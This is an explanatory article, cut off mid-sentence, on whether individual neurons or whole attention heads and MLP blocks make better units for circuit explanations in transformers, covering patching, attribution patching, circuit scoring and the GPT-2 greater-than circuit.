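# Neurons or whole components: choosing the unit for explaining what a transformer computes

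## What a neuron is, and what a component is, in a transformer

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Given a stretch of text, a transformer computes a score for every possible next piece of text. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until those scores predict real text well, but nobody designs the procedure that the finished weights carry out. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to reconstruct this procedure. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the task to reverse-engineering a compiled program into readable source code.

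To explain why a transformer continues "The parents" with "are" and not "is", we have to name the part of the network that made the difference. These parts vary greatly in size. The smallest is the neuron, which holds a single number, but a whole block of thousands of neurons can also count as one part. Researchers have disagreed for years about which to use, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing something about how a transformer works.

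### From tokens to scores

A transformer operates on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The first step turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is hundreds of entries long in small models and can run into the tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block followed by an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), and each block computes a new vector and adds it to the existing one. Elhage and colleagues call the running sum at each token position the residual stream. After layer i it is

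r(i) = r(i−1) + attention output + MLP output.

Blocks only add to the stream, so a later block can remove something only by adding its negative. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at each position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means that token is more likely to come next.

An attention block consists of several attention heads, which move information between token positions. For the current position, each head computes how much weight to give that position and each earlier one, takes a weighted average of information from them, and adds a transformed version of the result to the current position's stream. Textbooks describe the block as joining the heads' results and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to running each head separately and adding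 their outputs, so an attention block can be split exactly into heads.

An MLP block takes the vector at one position, transforms it and adds the result at the same position, so it moves no information between positions. A component is a whole attention head or a whole MLP block.

### The MLP block as a sum over neurons

The MLP block splits exactly too, though into far more pieces. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) writes out the sum, leaving aside constant terms:

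MLP(x) = a₁(x)·w₁ + a₂(x)·w₂ + … + aₙ(x)·wₙ

Here x is the vector that enters the block, and each term belongs to one neuron. The activation aᵢ(x) is a single number that depends on the input. The write vector wᵢ is a fixed list of numbers set by training, one for each dimension of the residual stream. A neuron therefore always adds a multiple of the same vector, and the input determines only the scale.

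In older models such as GPT-2, the activation comes from one input vector k:

a(x) = GELU(k·x)

The product k·x measures how well the input matches the pattern k. GELU is a smooth curve that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and pushes negative numbers towards zero, never dropping below about −0.17. The activation of a neuron of this type is either near zero or clearly positive, so a researcher can mostly work out what the neuron does from the texts on which its activation is high.

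Most current models use a gated form. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed several variants, and *Prox* (2026) names one of them, SwiGLU, as the most widely adopted, with Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. The reasons for its success remain unclear. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) recalls that Shazeer credited the gains to "divine benevolence". A SwiGLU neuron has two input vectors, a gate vector g and an up vector u:

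a(x) = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

SiLU, also known as Swish, is the function z/(1+e^(−z)), and its curve resembles GELU's. When g·x is strongly negative, the gate is closed and the activation is near zero whatever the value of u·x. When g·x is positive, the gate is open and the activation has the same sign as u·x. Since u·x can be positive or negative, a gated neuron can have a large activation of either sign. The neuron adds its activation times w to the stream, so a negative activation has the opposite effect of a positive one.

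The two signs also tend to go with different inputs. When g·x is large and positive, SiLU(g·x) is close to g·x, so the activation is roughly (g·x)(u·x), which equals ¼([(u+g)·x]² − [(u−g)·x]²). Large positive activations therefore go with inputs that lie along u+g, and large negative ones with inputs that lie along u−g. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, note that the two directions are close to perpendicular in practice and treat every gated neuron as two features, one per sign. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, likewise counts "poles" instead of neurons, where a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation.

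Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate opens only for negative activations, so −w represents "John". An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron does not mention John.

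The gate can complicate interpretation further because it also has a sign. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) recorded all four combinations of signs for the neurons of OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens of text. One neuron in the final layer has a write vector that closely matches the output token "again". From its weights, they expected mostly positive activations, but 67.7% had an open gate and a negative second factor, and the next token in those cases was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The connection to "again" appeared only when both factors were negative, which happened 17.34% of the time. SiLU dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, so two negatives multiply to a positive activation, and the largest of these occurred where "again" was a plausible next word, for example after "once". A list of the neuron's highest and lowest activations overall would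 not have shown this connection.

### A block with two neurons

As an example, a toy model has a residual stream two numbers wide, a vocabulary of two tokens, and one MLP block with two gated neurons. The first number in the final stream is the logit for "is" and the second is the logit for "are". The vector that enters the block is x = (2, 1) after "The parents" and x′ = (0, 1) after "The parent".

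| | Gate vector g | Up vector u | Write vector w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Neuron 2 | (0, 2) | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |

On "The parents", neuron 1 has a gate value of 2 and an up value of 1. SiLU(2) is 1.76, so its activation is 1.76. Neuron 2 also has a gate value of 2, but its up value is −1, so its activation is −1.76. The block's output is

1.76·(1, 2) + (−1.76)·(1, −1) = (0, 5.28).

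Adding this to the stream gives (2, 6.28), so "are" leads "is" by 4.28. Without the block, the stream would have stayed at (2, 1) and the model would have wrongly predicted "is".

On "The parent", the gate value of neuron 1 is 0, so its activation is also 0. Neuron 2 now has an up value of +1 and an activation of +1.76. The block adds (1.76, −1.76), the stream becomes (1.76, −0.76), and "is" leads by 2.52. Neuron 2 favors the singular verb when its activation is positive and the plural when it is negative.

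The first entry of the block's output on "The parents" is zero because the two neurons' contributions to it cancelled. No one could tell this from the output vector alone.

### Why the activations have natural axes and the output does not

The toy block's activations, (1.76, −1.76), are easy to confuse with its output, (0, 5.28). The activations have one entry per neuron, while the output has one entry per dimension of the residual stream. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "neuron" only for a single activation, computed after the nonlinearity. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability, also applies the word to the entries of a block's output.

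The narrower sense has a mathematical justification. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron's values separately, which ties the computation to the neurons' axes. For example, ReLU, a simpler relative of GELU that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if (1, −1) is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Applying ReLU along different axes gives a different result, so the axes are part of the computation. Interpretability researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis.

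The architecture gives no reason to expect any single entry of an MLP block's output to mean anything in particular. The block adds its output to the residual stream, and later blocks take their input from the stream through matrices that can combine its entries in any way. If one rotated the whole stream and adjusted every matrix that touches it to compensate, the model would behave identically (setting aside the normalization step at the start of each block, most of which can be folded into the matrices).

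Still, there is evidence that training slightly favors some axes. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared the residual streams of different language models on 627 sentences. They matched each entry in one model with its most correlated entry in another, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. It averaged 0.27 along the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is small but appeared in all 12 pairs of models. In a separate comparison of models at successive stages of training, the gap was close to zero before training and grew from there. Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the update to each weight separately, may be one cause. The best possible rotation gave much higher correlations than the models' own axes, so single entries of the stream are still poor units to interpret.

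### Circuits and interventions

A circuit is a small part of a model's computation graph that is thought to produce a particular behavior. Its nodes are the units of the explanation, such as blocks, heads or neurons, and its edges are the causal influences between them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, since it may do different things at each.

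To find out whether a unit belongs in a circuit, researchers change its activation and watch the output. Ablation replaces the activation with an uninformative value, either zero (zero ablation) or the unit's average over a set of texts (mean ablation). Patching replaces it with the value that the same unit takes on a different input, usually one that calls for the opposite answer. In the toy model, each intervention on "The parents" reduces the lead of "are" by the following amounts:

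| Replacement value | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.76 | 3.52 |
| Mean over both inputs | 0.88 | 3.52 |
| Value on "The parent" | 1.76 | 7.04 |

The same two neurons get different scores depending on the method. Patching doubles the apparent importance of neuron 2 because it replaces the push towards "are" with a push towards "is", rather than only removing it. Zero ablation has a different drawback. The unit may never be zero in normal use, so setting it to zero may make the rest of the network respond in ways it otherwise would not. Comparisons between studies are only fair if the studies use the same kind of replacement.

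Mueller and colleagues fit these interventions into a general theory of causes, in which the unit is a mediator between input and output. A mediator's indirect effect is the value of an output measure in a normal run minus its value when the researcher sets the mediator to a different value. Neuron 2's indirect effect under patching is 4.28 − (−2.76) = 7.04.

Work on circuits also uses "direct" and "indirect" in a second sense, to describe how a unit affects the output. A neuron's direct effect is the influence of the vector it adds to the stream as that vector passes straight to the unembedding. Every later head and MLP block at that position also receives the vector as part of its input, and the resulting changes in what they compute are the neuron's indirect effect. The toy model has no later layers, so all its neurons' effects are direct. In a deep model, most neurons have many layers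 above them, and an intervention that lets those layers recompute measures the direct and indirect effects together.

The logit lens, which Elhage and colleagues credit to a LessWrong user named Nostalgebraist, is a shortcut for studying the direct route. It applies the unembedding to a vector from the middle of the network, as if no further layers followed, and produces a score for each output token. Researchers can do the same with a neuron's write vector to see which tokens the neuron promotes and which it suppresses. For neuron 2 in the toy model, w = (1, −1) gives "is" a score of 1 and "are" a score of −1, and a negative activation reverses the signs. Scoring a write vector this way requires no text and no run of the model, but it misses indirect effects. If a neuron in an early layer mainly affects where a later head attends, its logit-lens scores may look like noise even though the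 neuron matters a great deal.

### Scoring a circuit

Once researchers have proposed a circuit C, they need to know how good it is. Arora and colleagues follow earlier studies in using two scores. Let m be a measure of the behavior, such as the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over many examples. Write m(M) for its value in the full model, m(C) for its value when everything outside the circuit is ablated, m(M∖C) for its value when the circuit itself is ablated, and m(∅) for its value when everything is ablated. Then

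Faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Completeness = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Faithfulness is the share of the behavior that the circuit produces on its own, and a perfect circuit scores 1. Completeness is the share that remains when the circuit is removed, so despite the name, lower is better and a perfect circuit scores 0.

Suppose someone claims that neuron 2 alone is the circuit for "The parents". With zero ablation, m(M) = 4.28, m(C) = 2.52, m(M∖C) = 0.76 and m(∅) = −1. Faithfulness is 3.52/5.28, or 0.67, and completeness is 1.76/5.28, or 0.33. Neuron 2 accounts for two thirds of the behavior and neuron 1 for the rest.

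The scores add up to 1 here only because both neurons feed straight into the logits. In a deeper model, the scores may not add up to 1. Suppose a later layer produced "are" whenever either neuron was active. Neuron 2 on its own would then have a faithfulness of 1. Ablating it would change nothing, because neuron 1 would still be active, so completeness would also be 1. If we measured only faithfulness, we could wrongly conclude that neuron 2 is the whole circuit.

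### Where to draw the nodes

These definitions don't determine what a node should be. The toy block can be treated as one node with an effect of 5.28, or as two nodes with effects of 1.76 and 3.52. Both descriptions are correct, and the first is shorter, but the second shows that one neuron distinguishes singular from plural by its sign while the other is active only for the plural.

Because a block has thousands of neurons, choosing between neurons and whole components involves a tradeoff. Mueller and colleagues describe a tension between capturing the true causes of a model's behavior and using methods efficient enough to run on large models. Whole components are few and quick to test, while neurons are numerous and some are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Polysemanticity led much of the field to look for units between the two levels, especially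 learned features, which a separately trained network extracts from the activations.

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues left MLP blocks out of most of their analysis, although these blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They wrote that the clearest way forward would need individually interpretable neurons, but they had found few. Tigges and colleagues argued in November 2026 that neurons are usable units after all. The disagreement is about which level of node gives a small circuit that scores well on faithfulness and completeness and whose parts have roles someone can describe.

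## How many neurons there are and what it costs to test them

GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that appears in many circuit studies, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. That makes 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, or 156 components. Each MLP block contains 3,072 neurons, so the model has 36,864 neurons.

The gap is wider in larger models. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, for a total of 458,752 neurons, compared with 1,056 components.

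Many of the largest open-weight models have a mixture-of-experts design, which divides a layer's MLP block into many small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. One example is Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model that Moonshot AI released in July 2025. Its published configuration lists 61 layers. The first has an ordinary MLP block with 18,432 neurons. Each of the other 60 has 384 experts plus one shared expert that processes every token, and each expert has 2,048 neurons. That makes 385 × 2,048 = 788,480 neurons in each of these 60 layers and about 47.3 million in the whole model.

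For each token, Kimi K2 uses 8 of the 384 experts in a layer plus the shared one, so it computes 9 × 2,048 = 18,432 activations in that layer. Over 61 layers this comes to about 1.12 million, or 2.4% of its neurons. The selected experts change from token to token, so a long prompt can involve far more neurons.

| Model | Attention heads | MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 × 12 = 144 | 12 | 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 |
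| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 × 32 = 1,024 | 32 | 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 |
| Kimi K2, all experts | 61 × 64 = 3,904 | 61 | 18,432 + 60 × 788,480 = 47,327,232 |
| Kimi K2, on one token | 3,904 | 61 | 61 × 18,432 = 1,124,352 |

A neuron that the model computes may still have an activation near zero, and a prediction depends on fewer neurons than are active.

### Positions, pairs and sets

The table counts neurons at a single token position, but circuit studies often count the same neuron at each position as a separate node. After "The secretaries near the cars", the verb should agree with "secretaries". A neuron that responds to plural nouns may be active on both nouns, but only its activation on the first should influence the verb. A researcher who patched the neuron at both positions together couldn't tell which activation influenced the verb.

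The number of nodes therefore grows with the length of the prompt. *AtP** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports 2.7 billion neuron nodes for Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model from 2022, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. That is about 2.6 million at each position. With whole MLP blocks as nodes, the same prompt would have 81,920 (80 blocks × 1,024 positions).

The number of edges grows faster than the number of nodes. At one position in GPT-2 small, every neuron can influence every neuron in a later layer. The 12 layers form 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, so there are 66 edges between MLP blocks but 66 × 3,072², or about 623 million, between neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, the number of edges between neurons is about 102 billion. To make the problem manageable, Arora and colleagues first kept only the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which left at most about 500,000 edges per example.

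There are too many sets of neurons to test them all. Sets matter because neurons can compensate for one another, and then only patching them at the same time reveals their role. As Mueller and colleagues point out, n neurons have 2ⁿ possible combinations. The 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small have only 4,096 combinations, few enough to test exhaustively, but the number of combinations for the 3,072 neurons in just one of those blocks has 925 digits.

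### One forward pass per node

Patching even single nodes takes a lot of compute, because each node needs its own run of the model. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda considered this acceptable for small models or coarse units, but impractical for individual neurons.

A cluster of computers that could run Chinchilla 70B on 100 prompts of 1,024 tokens every second would take about ten months to patch all 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a single pair of prompts. Researchers usually want an average over many pairs, because an effect on one pair may come from its particular wording.

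### Attribution patching

Nanda proposed estimating all the effects at once from gradients. The gradient of an output measure with respect to an activation is the rate at which the measure changes when the activation changes slightly. Attribution patching assumes that this rate stays the same all the way from the activation's original value to its patched value:

estimated effect = [a(x′) − a(x)] × ∂m/∂a

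Here x is the original prompt, x′ is the contrasting prompt, a is the node's activation, and m is the output measure. The gradient is the one at x. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on x and store every activation.
2. Run the model on x′ and store every activation.
3. Run a backward pass from m through the run on x. Training uses the same computation, and one pass produces the gradient for every activation in the model.
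4. For each node, multiply the difference between its two activations by its gradient.

Two forward passes and one backward pass thus produce an estimate for every node, however many there are.

In the toy model with two neurons, let m be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Raising the activation of neuron 2 by 1 adds its write vector (1, −1) to the logits, which lowers m by 2, so the gradient is −2. The neuron's activation is −1.76 on "The parents" and 1.76 on "The parent", so the estimated effect of changing the first value to the second is 3.52 × (−2) = −7.04. This exactly matches the result of patching because the neuron's output is added directly to the logits. In a real model, later layers make the response nonlinear, so the estimate is only approximate.

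Kramár and colleagues therefore use the estimates only to rank nodes. They then patch the nodes in order, starting with the largest estimates, a step they call verification. This makes an estimate that is far too low much more harmful than one that is too high. One forward pass exposes an overestimate, but a severe underestimate puts the node near the bottom of the list, where nobody will ever patch it.

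### How an important neuron can end up at the bottom

Kramár and colleagues identified two causes of such misses, saturation and cancellation, and proposed a fix for each. They call attribution patching with both fixes AtP*.

Saturation is easiest to see in attention. A head scores an earlier position by comparing its key vector with the current position's query vector, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1. If only one key changes, its weight follows the S-shaped curve 1/(1+e^(−z)), where z depends on the score. Suppose z is 10 on the original prompt and −2 on the contrasting prompt. The weight drops from nearly 1 to 0.12, a change of 0.88. But the curve is almost flat at z = 10, with a slope of about 0.000045, so multiplying the slope by the change in z gives an estimated change of only 12 × 0.000045, or about 0.0005.

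On Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, many of the badly underestimated nodes were queries and keys of this type. The fix computes the softmax exactly with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

A neuron's nonlinearity also has a flat stretch, where GELU or SiLU is close to zero. Kramár and colleagues avoid this flat stretch by using the neuron's activation after the nonlinearity as the node. This doesn't change the result of actual patching, but it improves the estimate by removing one nonlinearity between the node and the output. Attention heads and neurons in later layers can still saturate.

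Cancellation happens when a neuron's direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect, through one later layer, is −0.90, so the true total is 0.10. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large in magnitude, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues address this with a procedure they call GradDrop. They repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect raises the estimate to 1.00. In a model with 36 layers, the average is about 0.04. That is still too low, but it is about four times the original estimate and may rank the neuron high enough to be verified.

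Kramár and colleagues also tested whether cancellation caused the misses by examining the three worst among neurons that GradDrop corrected on one Pythia-12B prompt. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among nodes with any direct effect, which fits cancellation well. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between two indirect routes.

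### Savings on Pythia-12B

To compare methods, Kramár and colleagues counted the forward passes needed to estimate the nodes' effects and then confirm the K nodes with the largest true effects. In one test on neurons, Pythia-12B had to supply the country for a prompt that named Barcelona, and the contrasting prompt named Beijing. The model has 36 × 20,480 = 737,280 neurons and the prompt has seven tokens, so patching every neuron at every token would take about 5.2 million forward passes. With a perfect ranking, confirming the top 1,000 nodes would take 1,000 passes.

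Attribution patching fell between these extremes and took less compute than every alternative tested. The alternatives patched many nodes at a time, either in random subsets or in fixed groups that were then searched one by one. AtP* found important neurons that plain attribution patching had ranked far too low. It still missed some, but few enough that requiring only 90% of the top nodes reduced the compute needed.

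For neurons, the additional backward passes are not always worth the compute. Whether effects cancel depends heavily on the prompts, so averaging over many prompt pairs already reduces the problem. Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP* for a single pair of prompts, but plain attribution patching for neurons over a larger set. To check what the ranking has missed, they set aside the top 1,024 nodes, patch random subsets of the rest, and calculate a statistical upper limit on the largest effect among those remaining nodes.

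They expect the gradient shortcut to be more accurate for small units, because changing one neuron disturbs the network less than changing a whole layer, so the response is closer to linear. The shortcut is also more useful for neurons, because there are far more of them to test. They are less confident about using it for whole layers, but a model has few enough layers to patch each one directly, at least on short prompts.

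### Estimating edges

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applies the same approximation to edges. An edge's score is the change in what the earlier node adds to the residual stream, multiplied by the gradient at the later node's input. Scoring all the edges this way takes a small constant number of passes, rather than one forward pass per edge (*Beyond Patching*, 2026).

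Scoring the edges then takes more compute than the passes. Every edge needs its own multiplication of two long vectors, and Kramár and colleagues calculate that on Pythia 2.8B these multiplications take more compute than the rest of the method, even when each MLP block is a single node. With neurons as nodes, storage also becomes a problem. By their formula, a full table of neuron-to-neuron scores for GPT-2 small would have 11 times as many entries as the model's MLP blocks have weights. Filtering the neurons before scoring any edges, as Arora and colleagues do, avoids most of this computation and storage.

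### Integrated gradients and later corrections

AtP* dates from 2024, and researchers have since tested several other ways to improve on a single gradient. An older idea, integrated gradients, deals with saturation by averaging the gradient over n points between the two values instead of using only the one at the start:

estimated effect = [a(x′) − a(x)] × average of ∂m/∂a over the n points

In the attention example, ten evenly spaced points give an estimated change of 0.81, close to the true 0.88, whereas the single gradient gave 0.0005. Each point requires one backward pass, and Arora and colleagues used ten points.

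The amount of computation also depends on what is varied along the path. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) blends the two input prompts, so each backward pass covers all components. Varying one component's activation at a time is closer to real patching, but the passes must be repeated for every component. Zhang and Wang (2026) estimate in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that this takes about 25 days on one GPU for a single task, for attention heads in models with 8 billion parameters or more.

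Zhang and Wang traced most of the error in attribution patching to how later parts of the network respond, and found that the curvature of the patched unit's own nonlinearity barely predicted it. Their correction adds a second-order term, which accounts for how the gradient changes as the activation moves. They tested it on indirect-object identification, in which a sentence mentions two people, one of them gives something away, and the model has to name the other. On Llama 3.1 8B, a five-step version cut the average error on the five most important components from 19.8% to 3.5% of the range of true effects. On factual recall, the error fell only from 53.2% to 48.7%.

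For neurons measured after the nonlinearity, the basic correction reduced the error by only 2 to 7%. Zhang and Wang attribute this to the model responding almost linearly to changes in these neurons, as Kramár and colleagues expected. Zhang and Wang's main comparison leaves out AtP*, so it does not establish that the new correction is better than AtP*.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, instead worked on neurons directly. They found that the errors in attribution patching's estimates tend to share a sign on a given prompt. Their method patches a small sample of neurons, takes the median error, and adds it to the estimates for all the neurons it has not patched. It then uses the remaining patches to check the neurons with the largest estimates. With 256 patches per layer, the average error on Gemma-2-9B was 17 to 26% lower than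 when the same computing time was used only to check the largest estimates. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the correction adds little for someone who needs only those.

In the same experiments, the number of patches needed depended heavily on the behavior. A layer of Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons. To bring the total error for a layer down to 1% by checking the largest estimates, Zhang and colleagues needed 32 patches for subject-verb agreement, 2,416 for indirect-object identification and 5,664 (about two fifths of the layer) for factual completion.

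No method has performed best in every test. On a benchmark that uses whole heads and MLP blocks of Llama 3.1, Arora and colleagues found that edge attribution patching and *RelP* (2025), which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal, tied for the best average score. Integrated gradients scored slightly lower. On single neurons, RelP outperformed integrated gradients while using a tenth as many backward passes.

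All of these methods score one node or edge at a time. Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate scores for single units do not guarantee a faithful circuit, because units can interact when several change together. Researchers therefore still have to measure the faithfulness and completeness of the whole circuit.

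## One computation explained twice: greater-than in GPT-2 small

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) explains one behavior of GPT-2 small at two levels, first with whole components as nodes and then with neurons. The model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any number above 32 is a possible ending, and the model usually predicts one, although nobody trained it specifically to compare numbers.

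### The task

Hanna and colleagues generated the sentences from 120 nouns for things that last, such as "war", "dynasty" and "pilgrimage", with start years ending in 02 to 98 in seven centuries. They left out years such as 1700, which GPT-2 encodes as a single token, because the model has to produce the last two digits as a separate token.

They scored the model in two ways. The probability difference is the total probability of all years after the start year minus that of the start year and all earlier years, so it runs from −100% to 100%. The cutoff sharpness is the probability of the year just after the start year minus that of the year just before it. A model that always predicted 99 would have a perfect probability difference without comparing anything, but its cutoff sharpness would be close to zero.

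On 10,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had a probability difference of 81.7% and a cutoff sharpness of 6.0%. It gave the highest probabilities to the first 15 to 20 years after the start year, perhaps because wars and dynasties in its training text rarely lasted longer.

### Path patching

Ordinary patching measures a component's direct and indirect effects together. In GPT-2 small, for example, patching MLP 10 also changes the input to MLP 11, the last MLP block.

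Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced in their work on indirect-object identification, changes a component's output along one chosen route only. To measure the direct effect of MLP 10 on the logits, the steps are:

1. Run the model on a contrasting sentence and store the output of MLP 10.
2. Run the model on the original sentence, and let layer 11 receive the original output of MLP 10.
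3. Just before the unembedding, replace MLP 10's contribution to the residual stream with the stored one.
4. Compare the probability difference with that of the normal run.

The contrasting sentences, called 01-inputs, are copies of the originals in which the start year ends in 01. On these, a component that normally promotes years after 1732 will promote years after 1701 instead, many of which are too early. A component that ignores the start year will have the same output on both sentences, so patching it changes nothing. The test therefore picks out components that use the start year and leaves out those that only help with grammar or with predicting that a number comes next.

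The same method works for longer routes. To find which components affect the logits through MLP 10, Hanna and colleagues patched each component along two routes at once, one going from MLP 10 directly to the logits and the other passing through MLP 11 first.

### The circuit of heads and MLP blocks

Hanna and colleagues started at the logits and worked backward. Of the model's 156 components, MLPs 8 to 11 and one attention head in layer 9 had the largest direct effects. An MLP at the end of the sentence has no access to earlier tokens, so other components must bring it the start year. Further patching showed that six heads in layers 5 to 8 supply it to MLP 8, and the head in layer 9 supplies it to MLP 9.

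All seven heads attend from the last token to the final two digits of the start year. When Hanna and colleagues applied the logit lens to the heads' outputs, the highest-scoring token in the whole vocabulary was the start year itself. The heads therefore seem to copy the year to the end of the sentence, where the MLP blocks compare it with possible end years:

| Block | Years its output promotes | Performance drop, direct route patched | Performance drop, indirect routes patched |
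|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | Mainly the start year | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | Years after the start year | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | Years after the start year | 56% | 16% |
| MLP 11 | Roughly the first 50 years after it | Only route | None |

MLP 8 mostly prepares information for the blocks above it, while MLP 10 mostly acts on the logits directly.

To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues fed the original sentences through the circuit's paths and 01-inputs through the rest of the model. The probability difference was 72.7%, about nine tenths of the full model's. In the reverse test, only the circuit received 01-inputs, and the probability difference fell to −36.6%. It was negative because the circuit now promoted years soon after 01, which come before the real start year in most sentences. These tests resemble tests of faithfulness and completeness, but they use patching rather than ablation.

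This is a good explanation by the standards of circuit research. Eleven components out of 156 produce most of the behavior, and each one's role can be described in a sentence. But the comparison happens inside MLPs 9 to 11, each of which is a single node at this level.

### The neurons of MLP 10

Hanna and colleagues then path patched the direct contribution of each of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons. Patching most neurons barely changed performance.

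For each important neuron, they made a table with a row for each start year and a column for each end year, showing how much the neuron raised or lowered that end year's logit. None of these tables looked like greater-than. The fourth most important neuron promoted later years whatever the start year was. The tenth lowered the logits of all end years, but only when the start year was in roughly the last ten years of the century. The third had almost no effect for start years between about 10 and 50 and a distinct pattern for the others.

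Hanna and colleagues added up the tables of the top ten neurons and got an imperfect version of greater-than. With the top 100 or 200, the boundary between valid and invalid years became much sharper. Patching the top ten together had an effect equal to the sum of their separate effects. Hanna and colleagues saw the same kind of spread across neurons in the other MLP blocks.

### Why a single neuron cannot do it

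Let x be the start year and y a possible end year. A neuron's direct contribution to the logit of y is

T(x, y) = a(x) · b(y)

Here a(x) is the neuron's activation, and b(y) is the product of its write vector with the unembedding vector for y. Since the write vector is fixed, b is the same pattern for every sentence. (The normalization before the unembedding rescales each row of the table but does not change its shape.)

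Greater-than requires a different pattern of logits for each starting year. For 1732, the logits should step up after 32, and for 1760, after 60. Multiplying a pattern by a number can make its step larger, smaller or upside down, but cannot move it. Hanna and colleagues gave this as the reason no single neuron computes greater-than.

Linear algebra also gives the number of neurons needed. A table of the form a(x)·b(y) has rank one, and the sum of k such tables has rank k at most. As a small example, take start years 1 to 3 and end years 2 to 4, with a 1 wherever the end year is greater:

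| Start year | End year 2 | End year 3 | End year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Three neurons can produce this table, one for each column:

- Neuron A promotes only 2, and its activation is 1 for start year 1 and 0 otherwise.
- Neuron B promotes only 3, and its activation is 1 for start years 1 and 2.
- Neuron C promotes only 4, and its activation is always 1.

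For start year 2, neurons B and C are active and the logits are (0, 1, 1), as required.

Two neurons are not enough. Every row would then be a mixture of the same two patterns, and any three such rows can be made to cancel by multiplying them by suitable numbers p, q and r that are not all zero. But if

p·(1, 1, 1) + q·(0, 1, 1) + r·(0, 0, 1) = (0, 0, 0),

the first column forces p to be 0, the second then forces q to be 0, and the third forces r to be 0. The same argument works for a triangular table of any size, so n start years need n neurons. An exact table for the start years 02 to 98 would take 97.

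### Why ten neurons come close

An approximate table needs far fewer. A standard method, singular value decomposition, gives the best possible approximation of each rank. For a large triangular table of ones, the k-th pattern in this decomposition accounts for the following share of the table's squared size, meaning the sum of its squared entries:

8 / (π² · (2k − 1)²)

The first pattern alone accounts for 81%, the second for 9% and the third for 3%. The first ten together account for 98%.

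The first pattern corresponds to a neuron that activates strongly for early start years and has a write vector that favors late end years. The pattern is a reasonable guess at the answer, but it has no cutoff. For a start year in the middle of the century, the approximation is about 0.64 on both sides of the boundary, where the true values are 0 and 1.

With ten patterns, the approximation rises from about 0 to about 1 near the start year, but over roughly 12 years instead of in one step, so adding up a few neurons gives a blurred version of greater-than. Most of the missing 2% lies along this boundary. Real neurons are unlikely to match the ten best patterns, which explains why the results in the table for MLP 10 kept improving well beyond the top ten neurons.

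None of this depends on superposition, which is a separate reason a computation can be spread over many neurons. Even a network with more than enough neurons would need several for this computation.

### Limits of the rank argument

The count of n neurons assumes that the logits have to match the table exactly, but adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities that softmax produces. In the 3×3 example, the row (1, 1, 1) gives the same probabilities as (0, 0, 0), so two neurons would be enough if these three end years were the whole vocabulary. In general, this reduces the count by only one.

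A much larger saving is possible if the probabilities only have to favor valid years. Suppose one neuron has an activation of x + 10 and adds y/25 to the logit of each end year y per unit of activation, while a second always has an activation of 1 and adds −y²/50. Together they add

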